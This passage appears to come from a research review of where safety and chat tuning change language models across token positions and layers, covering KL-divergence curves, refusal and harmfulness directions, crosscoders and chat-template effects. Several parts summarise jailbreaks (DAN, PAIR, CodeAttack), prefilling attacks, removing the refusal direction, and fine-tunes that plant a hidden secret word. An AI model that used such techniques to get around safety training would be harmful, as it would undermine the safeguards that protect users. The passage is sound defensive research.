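The early peak could come from position itself, or from the choice between complying and refusing, which usually happens at the start of a response. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They compared Qwen3-0.6B's predictions with and without an instruction to refuse placed before the request, rather than comparing a base model with a tuned one. Their results therefore show where a safety prompt changes the predictions, and only indirectly where safety training would.

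The model without the instruction wrote 500 answers, half of them to plain harmful requests and half to adversarial ones. At each position $t$ of answer $n$, Fu and colleagues averaged the KL divergence in both directions:

$$D_n(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)\right]$$

Here $p_T$ is the prediction with the safety instruction and $p_S$ is the prediction without it. The average over all answers, $\bar D(t)$, was highest within the first 10 tokens and faded after position 30.

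For a particular token $v$, such as "Sure", let $O_v$ be the set of places where it occurs. The mean divergence at those places splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{|O_v|}\sum_{(n,t)\in O_v} D_n(t) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|O_v|}\sum_{(n,t)\in O_v} \bar D(t)}_{\text{position baseline}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{|O_v|}\sum_{(n,t)\in O_v}\left[D_n(t) - \bar D(t)\right]}_{\text{token-specific residual}}$$

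The baseline is the divergence expected from a token's positions alone. Fu and colleagues plotted the ten tokens with the highest mean divergence among those that occurred at least 15 times. These tokens included "Here", "Sure", "Certainly", "Title" and the double asterisk that begins bold text. Their residuals were larger than their baselines, so position alone does not explain their high divergence.

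Large residuals are partly a result of selection, because the plot shows only the ten highest values. But the method also biases residuals downward, which makes the large ones more convincing, because it attributes to position any effect that position and token share. In an invented example, half the answers open with "Sure" and have a divergence of 6 at the first token, while the rest have a divergence of 2. The baseline for "Sure" is then 4 and its residual is 2. If every answer opened with "Sure", the residual would be zero.

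Both predictions at a position depend only on the text before it, so the word at that position can't cause the divergence there. The residual is better understood as an effect of the choice of what to write next. For example, a high value at "Sure" means that the model was about to comply, while its copy with the safety instruction was likely to write something else.

Fu and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning trains all tokens too evenly because its loss gives each one the same weight. However, measurements by Qi and colleagues show that equal weights in the loss do not produce equal gradients. Fu and colleagues do show that training can target the early choice better. They trained the model on its own answers, matching its predictions at each token to those of a copy given a safety prompt. After this training, attacks that supplied the start of the answer succeeded against Qwen3-0.6B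 2.3% of the time, compared with 5.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 51.2% before either kind of training.

A comparison can also ignore position by averaging over it. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on safe answers written by the tuned version. For each token in the vocabulary, they subtracted the base model's probability from the tuned model's and averaged the difference over all positions. The ten tokens whose probability rose most on average included "I", "'m", "cannot" and "but", which are typical of stock refusals.

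Raising the scores of the top 50 tokens throughout generation reduced the success rate of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same with random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the top 50 tokens raised it only to 41.5%. A few words are therefore enough to produce refusals, but the model does not depend on them for most of the refusals it already gives. Averaging over positions also hides that a word like "I" often opens the answer.

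Much of the divergence on harmful prompts may have little to do with safety. *EOPSA* (2026) classifies the tokens at which a student model's predictions diverge from those of a safety teacher. Safety-related classes made up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the total divergence. On average, a safety-related token contributed about 2.3 times as much divergence as another token, but over half of the total came from function words and other stylistic tokens. Comparing a pretrained model with its chat version also mixes safety and style differences, since chat training changes both.

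### Training that changes the whole answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so safety training has more text to change. *SAVeR²* describes a method that starts with 100 examples in which the model assesses a request, explains why it is harmful, refuses, and suggests a safe alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewards safe reasoning as well as safe answers. Divergence from the original model's next-token predictions stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts.

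This is hard to reconcile with Bach and colleagues' explanation, because the model still learned from sequences of tokens and changed far into the response. It does not contradict Lyu and colleagues' theorem, which does not cover reinforcement learning. The theorem's assumption would also fail if the new safety reasoning was not predictable under the original model.

The curves in *SAVeR²* are not directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues. The "base" model in *SAVeR²* had already been trained for reasoning, so the comparison leaves out the changes that first turned a pretrained model into an assistant. The formula also does not specify which model wrote the answers. If the safety-trained model wrote them, high divergence at late positions shows that it reasons differently throughout the response, not that it would recover from a harmful opening. The average at position $k$ includes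 only responses with at least $k$ tokens, so the far end of the curve describes only the longest responses.

The low divergence on general prompts is partly due to the training method. The training included mathematics and coding problems and removed the part of each safety update that conflicted with reasoning. A different safety training method might change general answers more.

Safety training can reach later tokens without such reasoning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses 200 unsafe answers and measures how much less likely each of their tokens becomes:

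$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{after}}(y_t)}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the unaligned and aligned models give to token $y_t$ after reading the request and the answer so far. Between positions 20 and 100, the measure averaged 3.3 after the baseline training and 9.0 after training with a curriculum. With natural logarithms, this means the aligned model typically gave an unsafe token about 1/27 of its former probability after baseline training and about 1/8,000 after curriculum training. These values can't be compared directly with the 1.8 and 0.5 above, because this measure uses only the probability of the token in the text, while KL divergence compares the models' whole predictions.

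The result is still relevant to the question because the answers were unsafe, as in the original experiment by Qi and colleagues. Changing the training was enough to produce a larger late effect on the same kind of answer. Qi and colleagues likewise found that training a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals increased its late divergence on harmful answers.

Changes in next-token predictions can also concentrate around the decision to comply or refuse when training moves that decision to a new position. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to assess the user's intent first, then write a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. Reinforcement learning changed the predictions mainly in the assessment and decision. One version of the reward checks only that the decision is correct and that a reply follows it, so the training itself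 pushes the changes toward those parts. The comparison also starts from models already trained to follow instructions.

The same training can appear to change a model more or less depending on which answers are used to compare the model before and after. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on safety reasoning written by larger ones. For each prompt and answer, they averaged the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after this training across all tokens. Unsafe answers had a lower average than safe ones, although the two groups overlapped.

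Pathmanathan and Huang blame the overlap on averaging over tokens that have little to do with safety. They tested the average as a way to choose the safest of eight answers, picking the one with the largest change. This reduced the success rate of attacks by 17% to 32%, depending on the benchmark, but it also reduced scores by 30% on mathematics and 36% on general knowledge, so the method favoured differences unrelated to safety.

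Early concentration is well supported for chat models that learned to open with a stock refusal and are tested on harmful answers, but it is not a general property of alignment. The evidence that training matters is strongest where every comparison used unsafe answers. The reasoning results also suggest that training matters, but in those comparisons the training, the starting model and possibly the answers all change at once. A cleaner test would give one base model refusal training and reasoning training separately, then score both resulting models on the same harmful answers, refusals and ordinary replies.

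### Why these curves say nothing about layers

KL divergence compares the models' final predictions, so different internal changes can produce the same curve. Suppose one fine-tune adds a vector to the hidden state at layer 5, and the later layers carry it along unchanged. Another adds the same vector at layer 25. Both produce the same final hidden states and predictions, although the changes are 20 layers apart.

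The divergence curve also does not show which tokens' hidden states were changed by training. A change in a prediction could come from the hidden state that produces it, or from those at any earlier token that feeds into it. Hidden states late in the answer can differ even where the divergence is low, because some differences do not affect the next token.

A refusal-trained model's predictions on harmful answers differ most from the base model's at the start of the answer. A plain average over a long answer gives those opening tokens little weight, so this unevenness affects how researchers should sample tokens for a layer map.

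## Reading hidden states at different tokens

Researchers read hidden states to find where a difference arises inside the networks, and they must choose which tokens to read as well as which layers. In several studies, choosing different tokens would have led to a different conclusion about the same model.

### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* compares the hidden states at the last token of the user's text with those at the last template token. Although both tokens have access to the whole request, the researchers suspected that they carry different information about it, because tuned models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the user's text were missing.

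A simple comparison of harmful and harmless requests can't settle what each token carries. Tuned models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so any difference between the two sets could reflect either the harm or the refusal. The researchers therefore collected four groups of requests, including two in which the model made a mistake. The two groups with the intended behaviour served as reference clusters $C$. For the hidden state $h$ of any other request, the researchers computed

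$$s(h) = \cos(h, C_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, C_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

which is positive when the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. The two groups of mistakes changed sides between the two tokens.

| Group of requests | At the last user-text token | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and refused | Reference cluster | Reference cluster |
| Harmless and accepted | Reference cluster | Reference cluster |
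| Harmful but accepted | Closer to the refused harmful requests | Closer to the accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to the accepted harmless requests | Closer to the refused harmful requests |

The states at the last user-text token therefore group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token group by whether the model refuses. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens, averaging the score over the middle layers. Only the last user-text token grouped both sets of mistakes by harmfulness in every model. A probe trained on the two reference groups alone could do well at either token, but its score would not show whether it was detecting harmfulness or refusal.

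The grouping at the last template token could also have another explanation. The model might misjudge some requests there and refuse or comply accordingly, in which case the states would still represent harmfulness. To test this, the researchers derived a harmfulness direction from the last user-text token and a refusal direction from the last template token. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made the chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them. But in Llama 2 the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

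The researchers then separated the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions with a reply-inversion test. The prompt describes a user's request, such as making a cake, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so the correct answer to a harmful request is an agreeable word. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

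The harmless case alone is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the model already answered "No" without it. The slides for *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* also show a more informative harmful case. When asked about making a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". A direction that made the request seem more harmful should not have had this effect. However, "No" is an answer to the question here, not a refusal to answer. The test therefore supports a fairly narrow reading, that the refusal direction promotes the kind of words that refusals contain.

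These experiments used tuned models, so they show what the hidden states encode after training but not what training changed. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* compares models before and after fine-tuning, and reports that training them to accept harmful requests had minimal effect on how their hidden states represented harmfulness. Comparing how harmfulness is represented at the last user-text token could therefore show almost no change, even in a model that now accepts requests it used to refuse.

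In the exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked the difference between harmful and harmless requests throughout the training of one model, Olmo 3 7B, reading layer 15 at 39 checkpoints. A direction derived from the two sets of requests separated new requests with a score of about 0.9 or higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), even near the start of pretraining. When a language model reworded the test requests with different vocabulary, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. An almost untrained network can therefore appear to represent harmfulness because the two sets of requests use different words.

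The mistakes in the four-group design offer some protection against this problem. Harmless requests that models refuse often contain alarming words, which should have pulled them towards the harmful cluster but did not at the last user-text token. Running the same test on base models would still be valuable, because Maruyama and Pace found that the harmfulness direction changed sharply between the base model and the first instruction-tuned checkpoint. All seven categories of harm they tracked moved nearly together, which suggests a general reorganisation of the hidden states more than a new understanding of harm.

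Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer. For layer $l$ and token $t$, they subtracted the mean hidden state of 300 harmless prompts from that of 300 harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1:

$$v^{(l,t)} = \mathrm{normalize}\left(\bar h^{(l,t)}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h^{(l,t)}_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

Both directions come from the same 600 prompts, so their construction differs only in the token. Their cosine similarity therefore shows how much a single contrast depends on the token where the researcher reads it. In the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity peaked around layer 12 and was much lower from layer 20 to layer 28. A researcher comparing the two tokens would find nearly the same direction at layer 12 but two distinct directions at layer 27. Such interactions between depth and position make an averaged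 layer map hard to interpret.

Part of the late separation may come from what the model has to predict at each position. After the user's last word, the next token is normally an end-of-turn marker, whatever the request. After the last template token, it is the first word of a refusal or an answer. Late layers are close to the output, so the contrast at the last template token may largely reflect the choice between opening words. This would also explain the effect of the refusal direction in the reply-inversion test.

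### From the prompt into the answer

Chua and colleagues also derived both directions from the answer, averaging the hidden states over its first 32 tokens. To get harmful answers, they removed the refusal direction from the model's hidden states. They then computed a second harmfulness direction as the difference between the average states for harmful and benign answers, and a second refusal direction as the difference between those for refusals and harmful answers.

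At layer 27, the harmfulness and refusal directions from the response each pointed much the same way as their counterparts from the prompt, while harmfulness and refusal remained nearly at right angles to each other. At layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis. The same structure appeared in five model families. Because both response directions come from the same 32 positions, it is less likely that position alone separates harmfulness from refusal.

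Jailbreaks looked very different at prompt tokens than at response tokens. Chua and colleagues examined successful attacks of three kinds: DAN, which gives the model a persona without rules; PAIR, which rewrites the request; and CodeAttack, which hides it in computer code. At the prompt tokens, DAN scored high for harmfulness and low for refusal, PAIR scored low for harmfulness and high for refusal, and CodeAttack scored low for both. At the response tokens, DAN and PAIR scored high on both directions, like ordinary harmful answers, and CodeAttack showed a moderate signal. Without the response scores, it would seem that PAIR and CodeAttack succeed because the model does not register any harm.

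The plotted response scores probably look stronger than an average over the answer would. For each category, Chua and colleagues took the score at the token where it peaked, because the signals appeared at different points in different attacks. They also chose their layers partly because the directions separated cleanly there, although the patterns of the three attacks held in the other layers with the same structure.

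HARC uses these measurements to train the model to activate both directions together on harmful requests, at prompt and response tokens. This reduced the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 4.67. The similarity between the two prompt directions rose sharply in layers 25 to 28, stayed high in later layers and hardly changed in earlier ones. The training loss targeted layers 25 to 28, so the location of the change follows from the training design and is not evidence that ordinary safety training acts there.

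HARC starts from models that are already tuned, whereas *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The models answered "yes" or "no". At every layer, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the correct judgement, once from the average hidden state over the tokens of the sentence or passage and once from the average over the output tokens.

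At the input tokens, the base and tuned models had very similar curves. The tuned models scored slightly higher in the upper layers, but the peak stayed at the same layer. At the output tokens, the tuned models scored much higher, so how much instruction tuning appears to change a model depends on which tokens are probed. Averaged over tasks and models, the peak was around layer 15 for the input and slightly later, around layer 17, for the output.

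Waldis and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly changes how a model expresses information, and much less how it encodes its input. However, the hidden state at an output token such as "yes" contains that word, so a probe can score well there by reading the model's answer. Tuned models follow the instruction more successfully, which alone could raise their score. This problem fits the study's finding that the probe's predictions matched the model's answers most closely in the early layers, where a hidden state still mostly reflects its own token. Probing the token just before the answer would avoid the problem, because its state predicts the answer without containing it.

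The input result is also limited, because the probes tested only whether the hidden states contained the correct judgement. Training could change those states in other ways without affecting the probes' scores.

An intervention gives better evidence that the output tokens are important in general. Blocking attention from the instruction to all later tokens lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points, while blocking it only from the instruction to the text under evaluation lowered accuracy by 4 points. The instruction therefore has most of its effect after the model has read the text. The intervention does not measure how tuning changed the model's use of the instruction.

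### Traces of chat tuning and of narrow fine-tuning

A probe can find only the property that researchers train it to find. To look for changes without choosing a property beforehand, Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder, a small network that describes the hidden states of two models with one shared list of features, called latents. Given the states of both models at the same token, it activates a few latents and rebuilds each state as a weighted sum of vectors:

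$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

The activation $f_j$ of latent $j$ is the same for both models, but each model has its own vector $d_j$ for that latent and its own constant $b$. A latent is "chat-only" if its vector is close to zero in the base model but not in the chat model.

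The usual training method for crosscoders produces false chat-only latents because it penalises vector length, which can push the base model's vector to zero even when the concept exists in the base model. Minder and colleagues avoided most of these false latents by using BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and does not penalise length.

One study applied a crosscoder to layer 13, the middle layer, of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Some of the chat-only latents responded to harmful requests or to false statements by the user. Of all the chat-only latents, 40% activated mainly on template tokens, although these make up only a small part of most conversations. The crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has begun to activate in new places. Some of the latents at template tokens may therefore represent concepts that the base model already had but did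 not connect with those tokens.

Minder and colleagues next tested how much these differences affect the answers. They took 512 conversations with responses by the chat model, replaced its hidden states at layer 13 with other states, and ran the remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence from the unaltered chat model, starting at the second response token. With base-model states at every token, the divergence was more than three times as high over the first nine tokens measured as over the full response.

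Correcting the base states with all the crosscoder's latents removed 78% of the divergence over the first nine tokens and 59% over the full response. Over the first nine tokens, the part of the chat state that the crosscoder missed reduced the divergence less than half as much as the part it captured, but over the full response the missed part reduced it slightly more. The crosscoder would therefore seem to be a more complete account of chat tuning in a study of opening tokens than in a study of whole answers.

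The researchers also tested keeping the chat model's states at the template tokens and using base-model states everywhere else. The divergence was 0.507 over the first nine tokens and 0.239 over the full response. This was equal to or slightly better than correcting the base states with the more chat-specific half of the selected latents, which had removed 50% of the divergence over the first nine tokens. The baseline for those tokens must therefore have been about 1. Given the threefold ratio, the baseline for the full response was probably not much above a third. By this estimate, the template tokens account for about half of the early divergence but probably no more than about a third of the divergence over whole answers.

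The test leaves out the first response token. The model predicts that token from the last template token, where the chat model's state is in place, so the divergence would automatically be almost zero.

All these tests run the chat model's own upper layers, so the divergences reflect only changes present by layer 13. Training must therefore have altered the template-token states in the first half of the network in ways that affect the answer. Because the tests use only one layer, they don't show at which of the first 13 layers the change arises, or whether the template tokens would matter more or less at layer 20. They also don't separate the effect of the template tokens before the user's text from the effect of those after it.

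Fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves traces in a model's activations at the first few tokens of web texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some taught the models false facts about cake baking or other subjects, and others taught them to give risky financial advice or hide a secret word. The researchers averaged the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, inserted these averages into a special prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. At the best position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the training subject, depending on the model and the fine-tuning.

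An AI agent that received these results, and text generated by adding the same differences to the model's states, identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases when it could send five prompts to the models. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

The first five tokens are convenient to examine, but the change also appears at later ones. The researchers tested positions up to the 128th token and found that later tokens were generally less informative but still carried traces of the subject. The best position varied between models. The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. Because all the training texts share a subject, the model can reduce its loss by carrying that subject in its hidden states whatever it reads. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, and when the two kinds of text were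 present in equal amounts, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably.

The same method found little or no trace of chat tuning. Web text lacks the chat-template tokens where Minder and colleagues found many of the chat-only latents. Chat data also cover many subjects, so training on them doesn't push the model to represent any one subject at every token. Researchers often use narrow fine-tunes as inexpensive stand-ins for alignment training, but these results suggest that the tokens where a narrow fine-tune's changes appear are a poor guide to where alignment training's changes appear.

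### Two layer maps with a late peak

Most of the studies so far focus on selected tokens. Two studies from 2026 instead average over many tokens to map the effect of tuning across layers, and both find the main effect in the late layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning, using Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

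The inputs for the main curves came from seven benchmarks, including school mathematics, Wikipedia text, programming problems and toxic statements. At each layer, the researchers averaged each text's hidden states over all tokens and compared the averages between the models. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The distance between the two models' mean vectors stayed below 1 for most of the network and rose above 12 in the last five layers.

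Both models read the same texts, so differences between their answers can't explain this pattern. The equal weighting of all tokens is a more serious concern. The description of the setup mentions no chat template, so the map may contain no template tokens. If a template was present, its few tokens had little weight in any long text. The benchmark texts also aren't answers written by the tuned model, so the map gives no extra weight to the opening of a response, where chat tuning changes the predictions most.

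Averaging the vectors before comparing them could also contribute to the shape of the curve. A first token with very large activations can dominate the average and make two models look alike. Sun and colleagues found that these activations fade only near the end of the network in LLaMA2-7B. If the OLMo2 models behave similarly, the long plateau of high similarity and the late drop could partly reflect the first token. CKA subtracts the mean across texts, which removes a contribution that is the same in every text but not one that varies with text length. Repeating the analysis without the first token would show how much of the pattern remains.

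Another problem with the distance between mean vectors is that it depends on the size of the hidden states. Zhao and colleagues report that a measure of this size grew to over 500 in the last fifth of the layers, in both base and tuned models. The same relative change would therefore produce a much larger distance there than in the middle of the network.

Their other evidence avoids averaging over tokens but does not firmly establish that alignment changes appear in the late layers. The weight changes in the attention matrices of the 13-billion-parameter model rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. But these changes came from a new round of fine-tuning on a separate dataset, not from the training that produced the released model. When the researchers swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned versions of this model, accuracy on a general knowledge test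 changed by only 0.001 to 0.003.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the last layers change most but the middle layers are the best ones to train. In their experiment, fine-tuning only one intermediate fifth of the layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model gave 37.5% accuracy on school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for fine-tuning all layers. The layer with the largest measured change therefore need not be the one that matters most for learning a task.

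*The Convergence Gap* uses a different measure. At each layer $l$, it turns the hidden state into a provisional next-token prediction $p_l$ and compares this with the model's final prediction $p_L$:

$$G(l) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, p_L)$$

The raw readout obtains $p_l$ by applying the model's normal output step directly to the hidden state at layer $l$, skipping the later layers. The tuned lens adds a small trained correction for each layer. The curve compares $p_l$ with the same model's final prediction, so it shows how late each model settles on its prediction, not how far the tuned model is from the base model. In all six pairs, the tuned model was farther from its final prediction in the late layers than the base model was from its own.

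This study has stronger controls. In the main one, the tuned model wrote one continuation for each prompt, and both the base and tuned models then read it. When the tuned model's input used the chat template and the base model's was plain text, the tuned model's late gap was 1.181 nats larger than the base model's (nats are the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Without the template, it was 0.549 nats larger. The template therefore accounts for 0.632 nats of the late effect, which is more than half but not all of it. When both models read text written by the base model instead, the effect had the same sign, but the template made less difference.

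As a second control, the study matched token steps on the confidence and spread of the final predictions. A very confident final prediction is farther from a vague early one, so a tuned model could show a larger gap simply because it ends up more certain. After matching, the gap remained, at 0.425 nats with the raw readout and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens.

The study also swapped feed-forward networks between the models in overlapping early, middle and late windows, each covering about 40% of the layers. The table shows how much each swap changed the gap over the last fifth of the layers, in nats.

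| Exchange | Early window | Middle window | Late window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned networks into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base networks into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

The late window includes the layers at which the study measured the gap, so it had an advantage over the others. Random changes of matching size in the late layers moved the gap by only 0.003 nats, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the window's effect. But the result depended on the exact window. When the study varied the late window's width and position, one exchange that put tuned networks into the base model changed the gap over the last fifth of the layers by only 0.070 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero. The effect was clearer when measured over the exchanged window itself, at 0.365 nats. *The Convergence Gap* therefore treats the late layers as the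 most influential window it tested and does not claim a sharp boundary.

None of these controls separates token positions within the continuation. The curves average over many thousands of token steps, so the first few tokens of a long response have little weight. The delay could be largest at those tokens, or peak at a different depth there, without changing the average much.

The late-layer finding in *The Convergence Gap* is better supported than the late-layer drop found by Zhao and colleagues. The *Convergence Gap* finding holds with identical text, with matched confidence and without the template, though its size depends heavily on the template. But it concerns when predictions settle, and gives little evidence of where a change first enters the hidden states. Zhao and colleagues measured their drop in averaged states on benchmark text, and its shape may depend on the first token.

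Neither map rules out important earlier changes at a few tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the template-token states already differed by the middle layer in ways that affected the answer. Separate curves for template, user-text and response tokens would show whether the late peak appears in all three groups or comes mainly from the largest.

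## Running the same comparison with and without the chat template

In *The Convergence Gap*, more than half of the late-layer effect of tuning disappeared when the tuned model read plain text instead of its chat template. Anyone who compares a base model with its tuned version has three options for the format.

| Input format | What stays the same | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text for both models | The text, and normally the tokens | The tuned model runs outside the format it was trained in, so the trained behaviour may be weak or absent |
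| Chat template for both models | The text and the tokens | The base model may have had little or no training on the template's markers |
| Each model's usual format | Each model's normal conditions of use | The tokens don't line up, and effects of training mix with effects of format |

### What each format holds fixed

Two models may split the same plain text into different tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, describes a case where the base model and the first instruction-tuned release split text differently before turning it into tokens. The developers retrained the tuned models and relabelled the earlier ones as previews. A comparison that used those previews could have paired hidden states for different pieces of text. Checking first that the two lists of tokens match would catch this problem.

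The larger problem with plain text is that tuned models learned their behaviour from text formatted with a chat template. They refuse harmful requests less often without the template tokens that follow the user's text, so a plain-text comparison of refusal may find little change because the tuned model isn't refusing.

Using the template for both models also gives them identical input. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for the base and tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. For Dream, the template also adds a default system message, "You are a helpful assistant", to the base model's input. Only the tuned model was trained to treat this text as the start of a conversation.

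The third option suits comparisons of final answers. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of multiple-choice questions, gives base models plain prompts and adds system, user and assistant markers for tuned models. It uses only the probabilities of the answer options, so the difference in prompt length does not matter.

The difference in length matters for hidden states. A researcher could pair the word "France" in one prompt with "France" in the other, but in the tuned model's prompt the word comes after the template's opening. Its hidden state would therefore differ between the two formats even if the two models had identical weights. Running the tuned model in both formats and comparing its hidden states would show how much of the difference comes from the template.

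Differences in word counts can also reflect the chat template as well as training. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares how the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B answer introspective questions, using plain prompts for the base model and the chat template for the tuned one. The word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's answers and 35% of the tuned model's, while "philosophy" rose from under 9% to 34%. The paper notes that this comparison mixes the effects of training and the template, and suggests giving the base model worked examples in a matching question-and-answer format instead.

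### Training effects that depend on the template

Fine-tuning can appear to help or harm a model depending on the format of the test prompt. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems using one of five prompt templates, then tested it with all five. When they trained and tested with a longer instruction template from the Alpaca project, accuracy rose from 9.1% to 34.0%. When they tested with a minimal template instead, the same training lowered accuracy from 15.3% to 6.1%. Neither template contained chat markers, so a change in ordinary wording was enough to reverse the apparent effect.

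Safety depended on the template too. After training with a plain chat template, the model gave harmful answers to 11.0% of a set of harmful requests in the same template, up from 2.75% before training. Adding a safety prompt only at deployment reduced this to 1.1%, but when the safety prompt was used in both training and deployment, the rate was 18.1%. The researchers therefore recommend training without the safety prompt and deploying with it. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* that methods for restoring safety after harmful fine-tuning also depend on matching templates, and proposed a method that depends less on the match.

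These experiments measured answers rather than hidden states. They still matter for mapping where changes appear across layers, because a map made with one prompt format can miss changes that mainly affect behaviour in another.

### Special tokens that the base model has hardly seen

Before the first layer, a model looks up each token's vector in a table of input embeddings. Training adjusts these vectors, but it has no examples for a token that never occurs in the training text. Such tokens exist because developers usually fix the vocabulary before training the model, and often reserve special tokens for later use.

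Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed ways to find these under-trained tokens from the model's weights. In models with separate input and output tables, the input vector of an unseen token stays at its initial value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reserves three tokens that never occur in training, so that their unchanged vectors can serve as reference points for finding other under-trained tokens.

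The output table behaves differently because every prediction involves every token. If $h$ is the final hidden state, $e_v$ is the output vector of token $v$, and $p_v$ is the probability the model gives it, the loss $L$ for one prediction has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_v} = \left(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = \text{target}]\right) h$$

The bracket with the bold 1 equals 1 for the correct next token and 0 for any other. An unseen token is never correct, so each simple training step moves its vector by $-\eta\, p_v h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. These steps push the vectors of all unseen tokens away from the model's typical hidden states, and Land and Bartolo expect the vectors to end up pointing in a similar direction.

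Some models use the same embedding table for input and output. In these models, chat markers that the base model did not see in training may have similar input vectors, so the base model could have trouble telling a user marker from an assistant marker.

Land and Bartolo tested their indicators on OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public, and found that the indicators correlated closely with how often each token appeared in that data. They then asked many models to repeat suspicious tokens and counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained.

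This repetition test is less suitable for chat markers, because a model may often receive a marker as input without ever having to generate it. Jamba v0.1, for example, had clearly been trained on its start-of-text marker but gave it a probability of at most about one in 100 million. The other 1,542 special tokens in its vocabulary were untrained. For a template comparison, checking the input vectors is more relevant.

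Later research suggests that unfamiliar tokens affect more than the embedding. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the detection method GlitchProber found unusual attention patterns and activity in intermediate layers. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes another method, GlitchMiner, which searches for the tokens that make a model's predictions most uncertain. When a base model reads an unfamiliar template, either the unusual internal activity or the uncertainty could look like a result of alignment training.

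The addition formula for hidden states shows how a difference in embeddings reaches a layer map. Let $\Delta$ stand for the tuned model's value minus the base model's. At token $i$ after layer $l$,

$$\Delta h_i^{(l)} = \Delta h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(\Delta a_i^{(k)} + \Delta m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

The first term is the difference between the two input embeddings, and it remains in the sum at every layer unless later layers cancel it. The layers' outputs also depend on it, and attention can carry its effects to the user's text and the answer. Some of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found at template tokens could therefore reflect the tuned model's training on those tokens more than anything specific to helpfulness or safety.

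### Which base models have seen chat data

The chat template is more unfamiliar to some base models than to others. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers gave the chat markers random vectors before pretraining and left them unchanged until mid-training, a later stage that introduces conversations. The smaller model, XS.2, still trained successfully, but in the larger M.1, the mismatch between these vectors and those of ordinary tokens caused sudden jumps in the gradients and made parts of the network stop working.

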